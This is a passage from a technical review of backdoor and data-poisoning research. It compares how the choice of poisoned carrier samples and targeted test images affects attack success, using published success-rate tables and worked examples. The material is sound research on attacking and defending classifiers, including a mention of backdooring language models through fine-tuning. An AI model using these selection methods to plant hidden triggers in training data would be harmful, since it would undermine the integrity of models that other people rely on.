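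Li and colleagues do not report either of two useful tests. The first would use 500 images with adjacent ranks, such as 2,001 to 2,500. If these images did well, extreme scores would be more likely to be the problem. The second, which is better, would compare sets that are equally varied in content but differ in curvature, and sets with similar curvature that differ in variety.

The same pattern appears with another score. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a study with many of the same authors, measured how similar an image's representation in a pretrained network is to that of its triggered version. High similarity, like low trigger-direction curvature, means that adding the trigger changes little. Poisoning the 500 most similar images worked better than poisoning the 500 least similar, but random choice worked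 better than either. Drawing 500 images from the 5,000 most similar worked better than random choice.

That study does offer some evidence on diversity. It plots the training images with t-SNE, a technique for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and the 500 most similar images cover less of the plot than the other sets. However, distances in such plots are unreliable, and a set can lack diversity and also contain many images that are individually poor carriers. The study also presents a theorem in support, but the formula contains only distances between images, and the link to diversity comes from how Li, Sun and colleagues interpret those distances.

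A more direct test came from a different group in August 2026. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the candidate images into as many clusters of similar pictures as there are carriers, and takes the image nearest the centre of each cluster. It compares this with several control methods, using only 20 carriers in CIFAR-10 and a small patch as the trigger. I calculated the second and third success rates below from the differences reported in the paper.

 

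| Method of choosing the 20 carriers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Image nearest the centre of each cluster | 98.3% |
| Random image from each cluster | 90.9% |
| Random images with the same class mix | 87.4% |
| Random images | 81.2% |
| Images spread so that no candidate is far from a carrier | about 51% |

Taking one random image from each cluster gains only 3.5 points over random images with the same class mix. Choosing the central image in each cluster adds another 7.4 points. The method in the last row spreads the carriers most widely, so it has to include unusual images, and it does far worse than random choice. So variety alone isn't enough, and carriers seem to work best when each represents a common kind of image.

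This is some evidence that typical images make good carriers, although "typical" here means close to the centre of a small cluster and doesn't refer to curvature. Coverage may also matter less with 500 carriers, since a random set of that size already includes most common kinds of image.

### What curvature adds to FUS

Li and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 in 16 training settings, which combined four networks with different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. With 500 carriers, the average success rate was 87.1% for random choice and 92.3% for both FUS and FUS++. Compared with FUS, FUS++ did better in nine settings and worse in seven. In one VGG-16 setting, FUS++ was half a percentage point worse than random choice.

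On average, curvature doesn't make FUS more successful, but it cuts the search from 15 rounds to two. A random draw from the low-curvature pool beat FUS in the central experiment, but across the 16 settings, the same pool followed by a round of FUS only matched FUS alone on average.

A simpler filter may work as well. Li, Sun and colleagues combined FUS with their similarity score, which doesn't require a poisoned network. Averaged over four optimiser settings with blended triggers, this raised success from 94.7% to 96.8% for a ResNet-18 but lowered it slightly for a VGG-16, from 92.7% to 92.1%. The 2023 curvature paper compares FUS++ with FUS and with the similarity method, but not with the two combined.

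The gains shrink when the attacker controls only part of the training data:

| Share of the data the attacker controls | FUS | FUS++ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Half | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| A third | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| A quarter | 89.7% | 88.8% |

FUS++ works almost as well when the attacker has half of CIFAR-10 as when the attacker has all of it, but with a quarter, its lead over random choice falls to 1.7 points. The size of the pool may explain this drop. A quarter of CIFAR-10 contains about 11,250 candidates outside the target class, so a pool of 5,000 excludes only a little over half of them.

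Pool size also complicates the result for clean-label attacks, where FUS++ beat random choice by 7 to 17 points. A clean-label attacker can use only the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in the target class. If the pool was still ten times the number of carriers, it contained the whole class, so the curvature filter removed nothing and the gain would come entirely from forgetting events.

The gain of FUS++ over random choice varies on other kinds of data. It was only 0.8 to 1.2 points on AG News, a collection of short news texts, where the trigger was a single inserted word, and 2.5 to 3.1 points on a set of environmental sound recordings. The paper doesn't explain how it compared gradients for two texts of different lengths.

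FUS++ improved on FUS most clearly in a task where the network estimates a person's age from a photograph and the trigger is meant to make it output 20. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the typical distance from 20 was 3.7 years with random carriers, 2.4 with FUS and 2.0 with FUS++.

A variant of FUS leaves some doubt about why the method works. Li and colleagues scored samples by the network's final confidence in the target label instead of by forgetting events, and average success was between 89.0% and 91.4%. The algorithm as printed discards the samples with the lowest scores, which in this variant would be the hardest ones. If the code does the same, keeping easy samples also beats random choice, but if it reverses the order for confidence, the result supports keeping hard samples.

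### Class mix and swapped triggers

FUS chooses more images from some classes than from others. When the target class is "automobile", 19.6% of its carriers are trucks, compared with the 11.1% that an even split among the other nine classes would give. When the target is "cat", it favours dogs. So FUS might work simply because it picks more images from classes that resemble the target.

To test whether class mix explains FUS's advantage, Li and colleagues drew random carriers with the same class mix that FUS had chosen. Averaged over all ten target classes, these reached 83% success, the same as random carriers with an even mix, while FUS reached 90%. Xia and colleagues had found the same for four target classes in 2022. The advantage must therefore come from which images FUS picks within each class rather than how many it picks from each.

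This may not hold for very small sets. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, random carriers with a matched class mix did about 6 points better than ordinary random ones. With only 20 carriers, a random draw can leave out several classes. The difference is based on five runs, so it could partly be chance.

Li and colleagues also selected carriers using one trigger and attacked with another. Carriers selected with the Hello Kitty picture worked well with other triggers, but those selected with a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that efficiency depends on how the sample interacts with the trigger, not on the sample alone.

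This counts against using Garg and Roy's score to predict which images an attacker will exploit. The score doesn't depend on the trigger, so it can't explain why a set of carriers works with one trigger and not with another. It could still explain what good carriers for different triggers have in common, and the Hello Kitty result suggests that they share something. A good choice also doesn't always require knowing the trigger, since the central images that Yang and colleagues chose without reference to any trigger beat the FUS selection in all six of their comparisons.

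### Tests by other groups

No other group appears to have published a test of FUS++ or of trigger-direction curvature. Yang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper but test only the original FUS, comparing it with random selection on three image datasets with five runs per setting.

| Dataset | Trigger | Carriers | Random | FUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 20 | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 20 | 87.3% | 88.4% |
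| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 150 | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 100 | 93.3% | 93.8% |
| Imagenette | Patch | 23 | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| Imagenette | Blended | 94 | 86.3% | 92.6% |

FUS beat random choice in all six settings, by 4.2 points on average. Several of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, and the largest occurs where the results of random choice varied most, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points. Still, the consistent advantage supports the claim that forgetting events help to identify good carriers. The similarity method, which also draws at random from a filtered pool, beat random choice in five of the six settings. On CIFAR-10 it took 43 seconds to select the carriers, compared with almost an hour for FUS.

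The benefit of FUS also depends on how closely the attacker's trial runs match the victim's training. Xia and colleagues found that their selections still reduced the number of poisoned samples needed on CIFAR-10 by 14% to 59% when the victim used a different network or optimiser. Li, Sun and colleagues compared FUS with an ideal attacker who knows the victim's exact settings, and found that a mismatch usually reduces the advantage. FUS still did better than random choice on average on CIFAR-10 for every trigger and network they tested.

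For text, *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports hardly any difference between FUS and random selection when the attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning a language model. This agrees with the gain of about one point on AG News.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tested four ways of choosing which images carry the trigger: at random, or by one of three rules based on the network's uncertainty about an image. Random choice and picking the images with the smallest margin between classes did best in most cases. Picking images with low confidence or high entropy, which also favours images that are hard to classify, did worse.

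## Evidence that hard samples make better carriers

Most methods for choosing carriers score difficulty directly and keep the hard images, which seems to contradict the idea that typical, low-curvature images make the best carriers. The case for hard carriers is strongest in clean-label attacks.

### Why a clear airplane is a poor clean-label carrier

*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of clean-label attacks to the choice of carriers. A network can fit an ordinary airplane without using the trigger, but an airplane that looks unlike other airplanes is harder to fit from its own features, so the network is more likely to use the trigger, as it does in a dirty-label attack.

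A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a classifier adds a weight t to its margin for "airplane" whenever the trigger is present, and that t starts at zero. Each training step on a carrier raises t in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the classifier already gives to "airplane". For a clear airplane with a margin of 5, 1 − q is 0.007. For an ambiguous airplane with a margin of 0 it is 0.5, and for a clear frog relabelled "airplane", with a margin of −5, it is 0.993. The relabelled frog therefore raises t about as much as 150 clear airplanes do. And t has to pass 5 before the trigger can turn a clear frog into an airplane at test time. (Very early in training, before the network knows what airplanes look like, all three carriers count about equally.)

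Researchers make the same argument for other kinds of data. In graph classification, where a network might sort molecules by their structure, Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (2025) that clean-label attacks are weak because the ordinary patterns in target-class graphs overshadow the trigger. For text, Kirci and Gursoy argue that choosing carriers deliberately can help clean-label attacks more than dirty-label attacks, for which random carriers have been good enough.

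### Loss, gradient and forgetting

Yinghua Gao and colleagues tested three difficulty scores for clean-label attacks in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (2023). They trained a network on the whole dataset and picked target-class images with a high loss, a large gradient or many forgetting events. They counted how often the network forgot an unpoisoned image under its true label, whereas FUS counts how often a network forgets a poisoned one.

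In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reran the three scores on CIFAR-10 and compared them with random selection. They poisoned 1% of the training images (500 images, or a tenth of the target class) and changed no labels. Two of the triggers reduce the number of colour levels in the image, one in the blue channel only and the other in all three channels.

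| Carriers | Patch | Blended picture | Fewer blue levels | Fewer levels in all colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 53.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Highest loss | 52.7% | 59.4% | 28.0% | 47.9% |
| Largest gradient | 52.6% | 58.5% | 38.3% | 53.3% |
| Most forgotten | 71.7% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 78.1% |

Choosing carriers by any of the three scores works better than choosing them at random with every trigger, and the forgetting score works best by a wide margin. With the two faint colour triggers, whether the backdoor works at all depends on which samples carry it. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 94% to 95% in every case.

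Wu, Sun and colleagues then improved on forgetting by also considering which wrong classes the network assigns to an image. Airplanes that it mistakes for a bird, a ship and a truck at different times worked better than airplanes it mistakes only for birds. The best of four formulas for combining forgetting with this class information raised success to between 82% and 85% for each trigger. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the best formula differed between triggers and the wrong one could do worse than forgetting alone. With the blue-channel trigger, one formula's success rate dropped to 53.9%.

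### Odd images

Gao and colleagues' method needs the whole labelled dataset, while Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who holds only the target class, such as a supplier of pictures for one category. Their main method passes these pictures through a pretrained network and measures each one's average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class. They use the most isolated pictures as carriers, leave the labels unchanged, and again compare the results with random selection.

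On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 500 carriers, this raised the attack's success rate from 45.0% to 91.7% for a patch, from 37.6% to 52.9% for a blended picture, and from 60.5% to 80.6% for SIG, a trigger made of faint waves. Those results used a network pretrained without labels, and one pretrained with labels did slightly better.

Nguyen and colleagues also chose carriers from the easy end of the ranking. Narcissus, listed in the table, is a clean-label attack that optimises the trigger itself. It used only 25 carriers on CIFAR-10.

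| Dataset and trigger | Easy carriers | Random carriers | Hard carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 13.1% | 56.2% | 89.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SIG | 2.9% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus | 1.9% | 90.4% | 95.8% |

In the last row, hard carriers outperform random ones by only 5 points, while easy carriers make the attack fail. Much of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out the easiest images, and a random draw already leaves out many of them.

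This is the most direct evidence against typical images as clean-label carriers, because the score measures how far an image lies from others of its class without using a classifier's errors. The score is still related to difficulty. For CIFAR-10 airplanes, it had a correlation of 0.50 with EL2N, the length of a network's error vector early in training. When Nguyen and colleagues ranked images by EL2N, SIG also succeeded more often with harder carriers.

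The results on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, are weaker. With a ResNet-18 and a tenth of the target class poisoned, using hard carriers instead of random ones raised the patch trigger's success rate from 5.8% to 10.9%, still too low for an effective attack. A second method trains a classifier to distinguish the target class from 200 unrelated classes of objects and picks the images with the highest loss. With a VGG-19 as the victim, it did worse than random selection in all six tests with blended and SIG triggers. Apparently, a sign can be hard to distinguish from unrelated objects without being hard to distinguish from other signs.

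### Hard carriers with a changed label

Frog images relabeled as airplanes are all hard to learn, but some are harder than others. The clean-label argument doesn't specify which frog images to relabel.

Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, look for the frogs furthest from the target class. They train a network on a poisoned dataset for about six epochs and compute

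RD(x′) = ‖p(x′) − e_t‖,

where x′ is the image with the trigger, p is the network's list of probabilities and e_t has a 1 for the target class and zeros elsewhere. This is EL2N computed with the attacker's label. They keep the high-scoring carriers and search in rounds, as FUS does. Their argument is geometric: to fit an "airplane" that lies deep among the frogs, the network has to reshape its decision boundary more than for one that lies near the edge.

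Compared with random selection, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.7% to between 91% and 95% at the lowest poisoning rate in the results table, and from 92.7% to between 96% and 99% at the highest. The table lists those rates as 0.7% and 1.1%, but the charts for the same dataset stop at 0.14%, so the table's headings are probably ten times too high. Compared with selection by forgetting events, RD did about as well at the higher rates in the charts and better at the lowest, and its search took a fifth as many training epochs.

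The score works only early in training, though. When the scoring network trained for more than 15 epochs, the chosen carriers did worse than random ones. Wu, Han and colleagues explain that by then the network has nearly fitted the influential carriers, so their scores have dropped. The images that still score high may be of a different sort, on which the network never learns the trigger.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, choose carriers and train a network at the same time. Their method, LPS, alternates between one epoch of training and a new choice of carriers. For each image x it computes

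ℓ(x′, target label) − ℓ(x, true label)

and keeps the images with the highest values, taking the same number from every class except the target. The baselines are random selection and FUS, and the victim is a ResNet-34. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, or 108 images. In the third row the attacker wants the trigger to shift every class to the next one rather than to a single target.

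| Attack | Label | Random | FUS | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Changed | 62.6% | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Blended picture | Changed | 50.7% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Patch, every class shifted | Changed | 0.9% | 1.0% | 36.6% |
| SIG | Kept | 12.0% | 16.1% | 32.7% |

LPS also did better in most comparisons on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. At the lowest poisoning rate, 27 images, it had no clear advantage with the dirty-label triggers, presumably because 27 images are too few for a model to learn those triggers, whichever ones are chosen.

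FUS gains little over random choice here, perhaps partly because the set-up changed. Xia and colleagues added poisoned copies to the dataset and kept the originals, while Zhu and colleagues replaced the originals. If the clean frog stays in the training set with the label "frog", the network can fit the poisoned copy, labelled "airplane", only by using the trigger. If the original is gone, the network can memorise that particular frog as an airplane without using the trigger.

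### Carriers near the centre of their class

In *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (2025), Wei, He and colleagues don't use difficulty. They estimate how much each triggered training image would change the loss on triggered validation images, using influence functions:

φ(x′) = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ g(x′).

Here g(x′) is the gradient of the carrier's loss with respect to the weights, gᵥ is the same gradient averaged over the validation images, and H is the Hessian with respect to the weights, so the formula does not involve input curvature. The experiments change the labels and compare the method with random selection, FUS, RD and a score based on fine image detail.

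Estimating influence for every image takes a lot of computation, so they consider only the images nearest to the class prototype, the average of the class in a network's feature space. They justify this with a small experiment on artificial data, in which carriers near the prototype had the most influence on the backdoor. This restriction turned out to improve the attack as well as speed it up. With a faint blended trigger and a 1% poisoning rate, success changed as follows:

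| Search | ImageNet-10 | Raf-db (facial expressions) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 64.5% | 79.9% |
| All images, equal numbers per class | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| Nearest tenth of each class | 68.9% | 83.2% |
| Nearest tenth, equal numbers per class | 70.9% | 84.9% |

A restricted search can't find images with higher influence scores than the full search would, so the gain of 3 to 4 points must mean that closeness to the prototype predicts a good carrier in some way that the influence estimate doesn't capture. The estimate may not be very good. As printed, the formula gives negative values to helpful carriers, while the selection rule keeps the highest values. The code may well reverse the sign, but the comparison of success rates is more reliable evidence than the scores.

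In a dirty-label attack, the most ordinary frog images made better carriers than a selection from all frog images. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for airplane images in a clean-label attack. Yang and colleagues' finding that central images make the best carriers agrees with Wei's, and their carriers also came from many classes.

### Easy as a frog, hard as an airplane

These results may be compatible if difficulty depends on the label, as already suggested for FUS. Two studies could then reach opposite conclusions about whether good carriers are "hard" even if both select the same clear image of a frog.

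The LPS criterion states this almost literally. Its first term is high if the triggered image is hard to learn under the attacker's label, and its second term costs the least if the clean image is easy under its own. The two terms are also closer than they look. Only one part of the cross-entropy loss depends on the label, namely the logit that it subtracts. If the trigger has no effect yet, the rest cancels and the criterion becomes

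f_true − f_target,

the frog logit minus the airplane logit. At that stage LPS just picks the frogs that the network is least inclined to call airplanes.

Zhu and colleagues found that, compared with FUS, LPS chose pictures with distinctive, easily remembered patterns. They take this to mean that the network classifies the clean versions with more confidence. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the idea, and it rests on looking at a few examples from Tiny-ImageNet. But Wei's prototypes and Wu and Han's picture of the best carrier as a point deep inside another class suggest the same thing.

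Zhu and colleagues also counted forgetting events while training the victim on each method's carriers, and found few for the LPS carriers. They conclude that carriers the network rarely forgets produce a better backdoor, the reverse of what Xia and colleagues concluded. However, I would expect a low count if LPS works for any reason, because a network that has learned the trigger should rarely forget images that contain it.

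 The count may be an effect of the good backdoor and not its cause.

The LPS carriers were also more alike within each class than the FUS carriers. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that low-curvature carriers fail when they are too similar, although LPS does require variety across classes. When target-class images were already allowed, removing that requirement cut patch success from 75.3% to 71.5%.

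Garg and Roy's curvature score could be useful in a dirty-label attack after all. The images it ranks lowest are the ones networks classify most confidently, and those should be the hardest to relearn under a false label. None of these studies ranks carriers by that score, so this is a guess.

### When the trigger barely changes the image

A second explanation is that a low trigger-direction curvature, the score Li and colleagues used, may mean that the trigger makes little difference to the network. This would fit the similarity results of Li, Sun and colleagues. Li, Sun and colleagues call very similar pairs of clean and triggered images "challenging samples", because the two images have different labels. They also found that the carriers chosen by FUS were more similar to their triggered versions than random images were to theirs.

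Extending the two-class example from the last section shows how this relates to sample difficulty. A positive margin still means "frog", and the last column is the loss of the triggered image under the label "airplane".

| Image | Margin without and with the trigger | Trigger-direction curvature | Loss as "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear frog, trigger works | 5, −5 | 1.97 | 0.007 |
| Ambiguous frog, trigger has little effect | 1, 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
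| Clear frog, trigger fails | 5, 3 | 0.08 | 3.05 |
| Ambiguous airplane | 0, −2 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Clear airplane | −5, −7 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Among the three frogs, the ones with lower curvature have higher loss under the attacker's label. Ranking them by lowest trigger-direction curvature or by highest RD would give the same order. On this reading, "low curvature" and "hard" describe the same carriers, and the conflict comes from the names of the scores.

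The data partly support this. The FUS carriers had both lower curvature and higher similarity than random ones, as expected. But no one has reported the correlation between the two scores, and the similarity study used a network trained without the trigger, while the curvature study used a poisoned one.

Carriers from the extremes of the similarity, curvature and late RD rankings did worse than random ones, and the explanation has to account for this too. An image in which the network can't detect the trigger at all is as hard as a carrier can be, but it is useless to the attacker. A useful carrier probably has to be hard to learn without the trigger and possible to learn with it. This is an inference from three separate experiments, and lack of variety among the carriers could explain at least the similarity and curvature results.

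A network can distinguish images that look alike to a person. Wu, Sun and colleagues put a black patch on images that are already dark in that corner, to hide it from human inspectors. They argue that the network can still detect a block of pixels that are exactly zero.

### Whether the two attacks need different carriers

The last two rows of the table support the remaining possibility, that dirty-label and clean-label attacks need different images. A clear airplane has very low trigger-direction curvature and a loss close to zero, so it is a poor carrier. An ambiguous airplane has higher curvature and a higher loss. Low curvature therefore goes with a low loss among the airplanes, whereas it went with a high loss among the frogs.

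The same reversal should occur with Garg and Roy's curvature score. Low-curvature frog images would be hard to learn when labelled as airplanes, while low-curvature airplane images would be easy to learn under that label. If so, choosing low-curvature samples would help a dirty-label attacker and hurt a clean-label one, even though both want carriers that are hard to learn under their final labels.

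The published results are consistent with this, but the evidence comes from separate studies. Wei and Yang found that images near the centre of their class made good carriers when their labels were changed. Nguyen found that isolated images made good carriers when their labels were left unchanged, but did not test dirty-label attacks. The studies also used different datasets, triggers and numbers of carriers, so the contrast between their results could have another cause.

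One comparison does cover both attacks. Li, Sun and colleagues describe an earlier method that puts the trigger on outliers, the images hardest to classify. It was designed for a clean-label attack on a two-class detector, and they say it performs less well with changed labels and more classes. Since both things change at once, it isn't clear which one weakens the method.

LPS and FUS help in both kinds of attack, but this doesn't show that the same images suit both, because each method's scores depend on the carrier's label. FUS counts how often the network forgets a carrier under whatever label it has. In a clean-label attack, the two labels in the LPS formula are the same, so LPS measures how much the trigger raises an airplane's loss. It can therefore select a clear airplane whose features the trigger hides, which Gao and colleagues' loss score would pass over. Either way, the network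 can't easily recognise the image as an airplane without using the trigger.

To separate these explanations, an experiment would compare one curvature score with several difficulty scores under both attacks, using the same dataset, network, trigger and number of carriers. The difficulty scores would have to include the loss under the true label and the loss under the attacker's label, because the answer depends on which of these losses curvature tracks. Carriers should also come from successive bands of each ranking, because the highest- and lowest-ranked samples can both make poor carriers. If low-curvature bands did well with changed labels and badly with unchanged ones, difficulty under the assigned label would explain most of what curvature seems to predict. If they did well under both attacks, curvature would be measuring something that the difficulty scores miss.

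## Low-curvature samples as targets of an attack

"Easier to exploit" can also mean that an attacker can more easily get the model to misclassify the sample. In a targeted attack, the attacker poisons other images and leaves the target image unaltered, and the target doesn't have to be in the training set.

Typical inputs are probably harder targets than unusual ones, at least for well-trained image classifiers. No published study of vulnerable targets appears to have measured input loss curvature, so the argument that low-curvature inputs are harder targets relies on two properties that tend to accompany low curvature: a large margin and many similar images in the training set.

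### Outnumbering the neighbours

Suppose a training set contains 100 nearly identical photographs of a truck, all labelled "truck", and an attacker adds m more copies labelled "frog". A network that can't tell the copies apart does best by giving "frog" a probability of m/(100 + m), so the attacker needs more than 100 copies to change the predicted label. For a truck photograph with no close neighbours, one or two copies might be enough.

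In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues prove a version of this for data that fall into separate groups, or subpopulations. They assume a learner that classifies each group using only the training samples in it. If the smallest group contains a fraction α of the n training samples, an attack with fewer than 2αn poisoned samples succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). For a group of 100 images in a training set of 50,000, an attack with fewer than 200 poisoned images will almost certainly succeed. The theorem shows that a small group can be attacked with few poisoned samples, but it doesn't show that attacking a large group requires many.

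Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the best possible learner needs n clean samples to classify a given input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N. Ignoring constant factors, an image that takes 100 samples to learn could withstand at most about 500 poisoned samples in a set of 50,000, and one that takes 10,000 could withstand about five. The intuition is that if the set contained more poison than this, n random samples from it would usually include some.

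Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture only for a few idealised tasks. The conjecture also describes the best achievable defence, so under ordinary training an easy image may withstand far less poisoning than the conjectured limit.

### Whether one poison can affect a whole region

Typical inputs may also be easier targets. If a network gives nearly the same output for a whole region of similar images, a poisoned sample that changes that output at one point may change it throughout the region. Low curvature might indicate such a region.

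The weakness of this argument is that smoothness also lets each correctly labelled image in the region influence the network's answer for its neighbours. Smoothness may therefore increase the damage from a successful attack without making success more likely. In the truck example, the attacker would need 101 false copies to cause the first misclassification, but the same copies would change the answer for every similar truck in the test set.

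Jagielski and colleagues provide the closest evidence on spreading. They divided CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters using a network's internal representation, added mislabelled images from one cluster and measured accuracy on unseen test images from the same cluster. With a VGG-16 and 126 mislabelled images, about as many as the cluster's clean ones, accuracy in the most vulnerable cluster fell by 74 points. Halving the ratio of mislabelled to clean images still caused a fall of 43 points. The mislabelled images therefore affected unseen images in the same cluster, even when the clean images outnumbered them.

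They also attacked 30 test images at a time with 500 poisoned training images. On average, the network misclassified 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, against 7.2% when they were random images from one class. In another test, the attacker altered a single training image to try to make a network misclassify 30 dog photographs. In the five most successful of ten attacks, the network misclassified 60% of clustered targets and 24% of random ones.

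So one poisoned image can affect several similar targets. But in these last two tests the attacker designed the poison for all 30 targets at once, and the comparison was between similar and dissimilar targets, not typical and odd ones. Jagielski and colleagues didn't check whether the vulnerable clusters had low curvature.

### Which test images resist poisoning

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, compared individual targets directly. Before any attack, they trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 data 100 times, for 40 epochs each, and computed for every test image

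EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (100 × 40),

counting one prediction per epoch. Ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, is high for images that networks learn early and rarely misclassify afterwards, so it measures two of the senses of learnability.

The main attack, gradient matching, makes barely visible changes to training images so that training on them moves the weights in the direction that would misclassify the target. The labels stay the same, and the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the attacker's chosen class. Poisoning 1% of the training data worked 79% of the time on average against the first 100 airplanes in the test set. Success varied widely, with 59% of the combinations of image and chosen class succeeding in all eight trials and 17% succeeding in fewer than 40% of them.

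Xu and colleagues then attacked the images with the highest and lowest EPA. The last two attacks in the table retrain only the final layer of a pretrained network.

| Attack | Highest EPA (easy to classify) | Lowest EPA (hard to classify) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, airplanes, 1% poison | 47.3% | 93.8% |
| Gradient matching, dogs, 0.1% poison | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| Feature collision, 1% poison | 1.2% | 28.4% |
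| Bullseye polytope, 1% poison | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Some hard images count as attack successes even without poisoning because a clean network already assigns them to the attacker's chosen class. This happened in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations. If all of these involved hard images and were spread evenly across classes, excluding them would still leave the success rate for hard airplanes at about 92%. For the two attacks on pretrained networks, Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean run ended up classifying correctly, and the gap remained large.

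EPA is much less informative away from the extremes. Among 200 random airplane images, its correlation with attack success was −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for bullseye polytope. In one test of gradient matching on a VGG-13, the success rate was 9% for the easiest images, 97% for those in the middle and 100% for the hardest. Perhaps only the very easiest images resist gradient matching.

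Extra poison didn't remove this resistance. For the ten easiest images in one test, the attack's success rate rose only from 64% to 73% when the poisoning rate went from 1% to 5%. The ten hardest reached 70% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The number of neighbours alone doesn't easily explain this, since five times as much poison should then have made more difference.

The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The images with the lowest EPA were the hardest to poison in three of four comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. They tested only one target class on TinyImageNet, so it isn't clear how general this result is.

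### Confidence in the finished network

One result from Xu and colleagues is a reason not to use curvature from a finished network to predict poisoning difficulty. They compared two groups of airplane images that an attacker wanted classified as birds. The higher-EPA group had an average final confidence of 0.9985, and attacks on it succeeded 47% of the time. The lower-EPA group, restricted to images the network classified confidently, had an average final confidence of 0.9999, but attacks on it succeeded 91% of the time.

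If the logits had the same slopes in both groups, the Hessian formula would give the more vulnerable airplanes about 15 times less curvature. Curvature averaged over training might predict vulnerability better, because it also reflects how long an image spent near the decision boundary. For future work, Xu and colleagues suggest testing how much an image's gradients vary during training as a measure of difficulty.

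Two of their other measures depend on the attacker's chosen class, unlike the two usual curvature scores. One of them, poisoning distance, is the smallest step size at which a single gradient step in the weights makes the network assign the chosen label to the target. For frogs, the average distance was 0.137 for the class with the lowest attack success (83%) and 0.112 for the class with the highest (98%). For horses, the class with the highest attack success had the larger average distance.

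Poisoning distance shows why input curvature may be a poor guide to a sample's exposure to poisoning. An example is the one-dimensional classifier with a weight of 2, plus a trainable bias that starts at zero. For a sample at x with label +1, a gradient step of size η towards the wrong label lowers its logit by ηq(x² + 1), where q is the probability of the correct label. The prediction flips when η exceeds 2x / [q(x² + 1)].

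| Distance from boundary, x | Local input curvature | Poisoning distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| 2.5 | 0.027 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.38 |

The flattest sample is the furthest from the boundary, yet flipping its prediction takes the smallest change in the weights, because a large input magnifies the effect of that change. Typical images needn't be large in this sense, so the example doesn't predict that they are vulnerable. It only shows that a flat loss and a large margin don't guarantee resistance to poisoning.

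### Margin and the rest of the data

Experiments on linear classifiers help separate margin from the influence of other samples. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked 12,317 groups of points in synthetic two-dimensional datasets. For each group, they recorded the fewest poisoned points needed to make a classifier misclassify half the group.

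Groups were harder to attack on average when the two classes were well separated. In one poorly separated dataset, attacking even the most resistant group shown required poison equal to only 3.5% of the training set. In a well-separated dataset, attacking the groups shown required between 5% and 36%. Two groups in the well-separated dataset were similar in size and about equally far from the boundary, and the clean classifier got every point in both right, but attacking one required twice as much poison as attacking the other.

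The rise in loss on the clean data when a classifier has to misclassify the group predicted the difference. If a group lies close to the boundary but is surrounded by points that the classifier gets right, moving the boundary past it misclassifies those points too, which raises the loss. The group's own loss and accuracy, which reflect its margin, were poor predictors. Rose and colleagues found the same on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income.

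Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared whole datasets under indiscriminate attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy, in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They added 3% poison and reported the most damaging of several attacks on a linear classifier.

| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Increase in error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
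| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 |
| Dog or fish photographs | 0.8% | 7.9 |
| Enron spam emails | 2.9% | 31.9 |
| Enron without emails near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 |

Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary made the clean task almost perfect but didn't protect it at all. Two other properties explain the results better. A dataset resists poisoning if its classes are far apart relative to the variation within them, and if the attacker can't place poison far outside the normal range. Suya and colleagues show that the error after even the best attack is at most

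clean loss + ε × (largest loss that a poisoned point can have),

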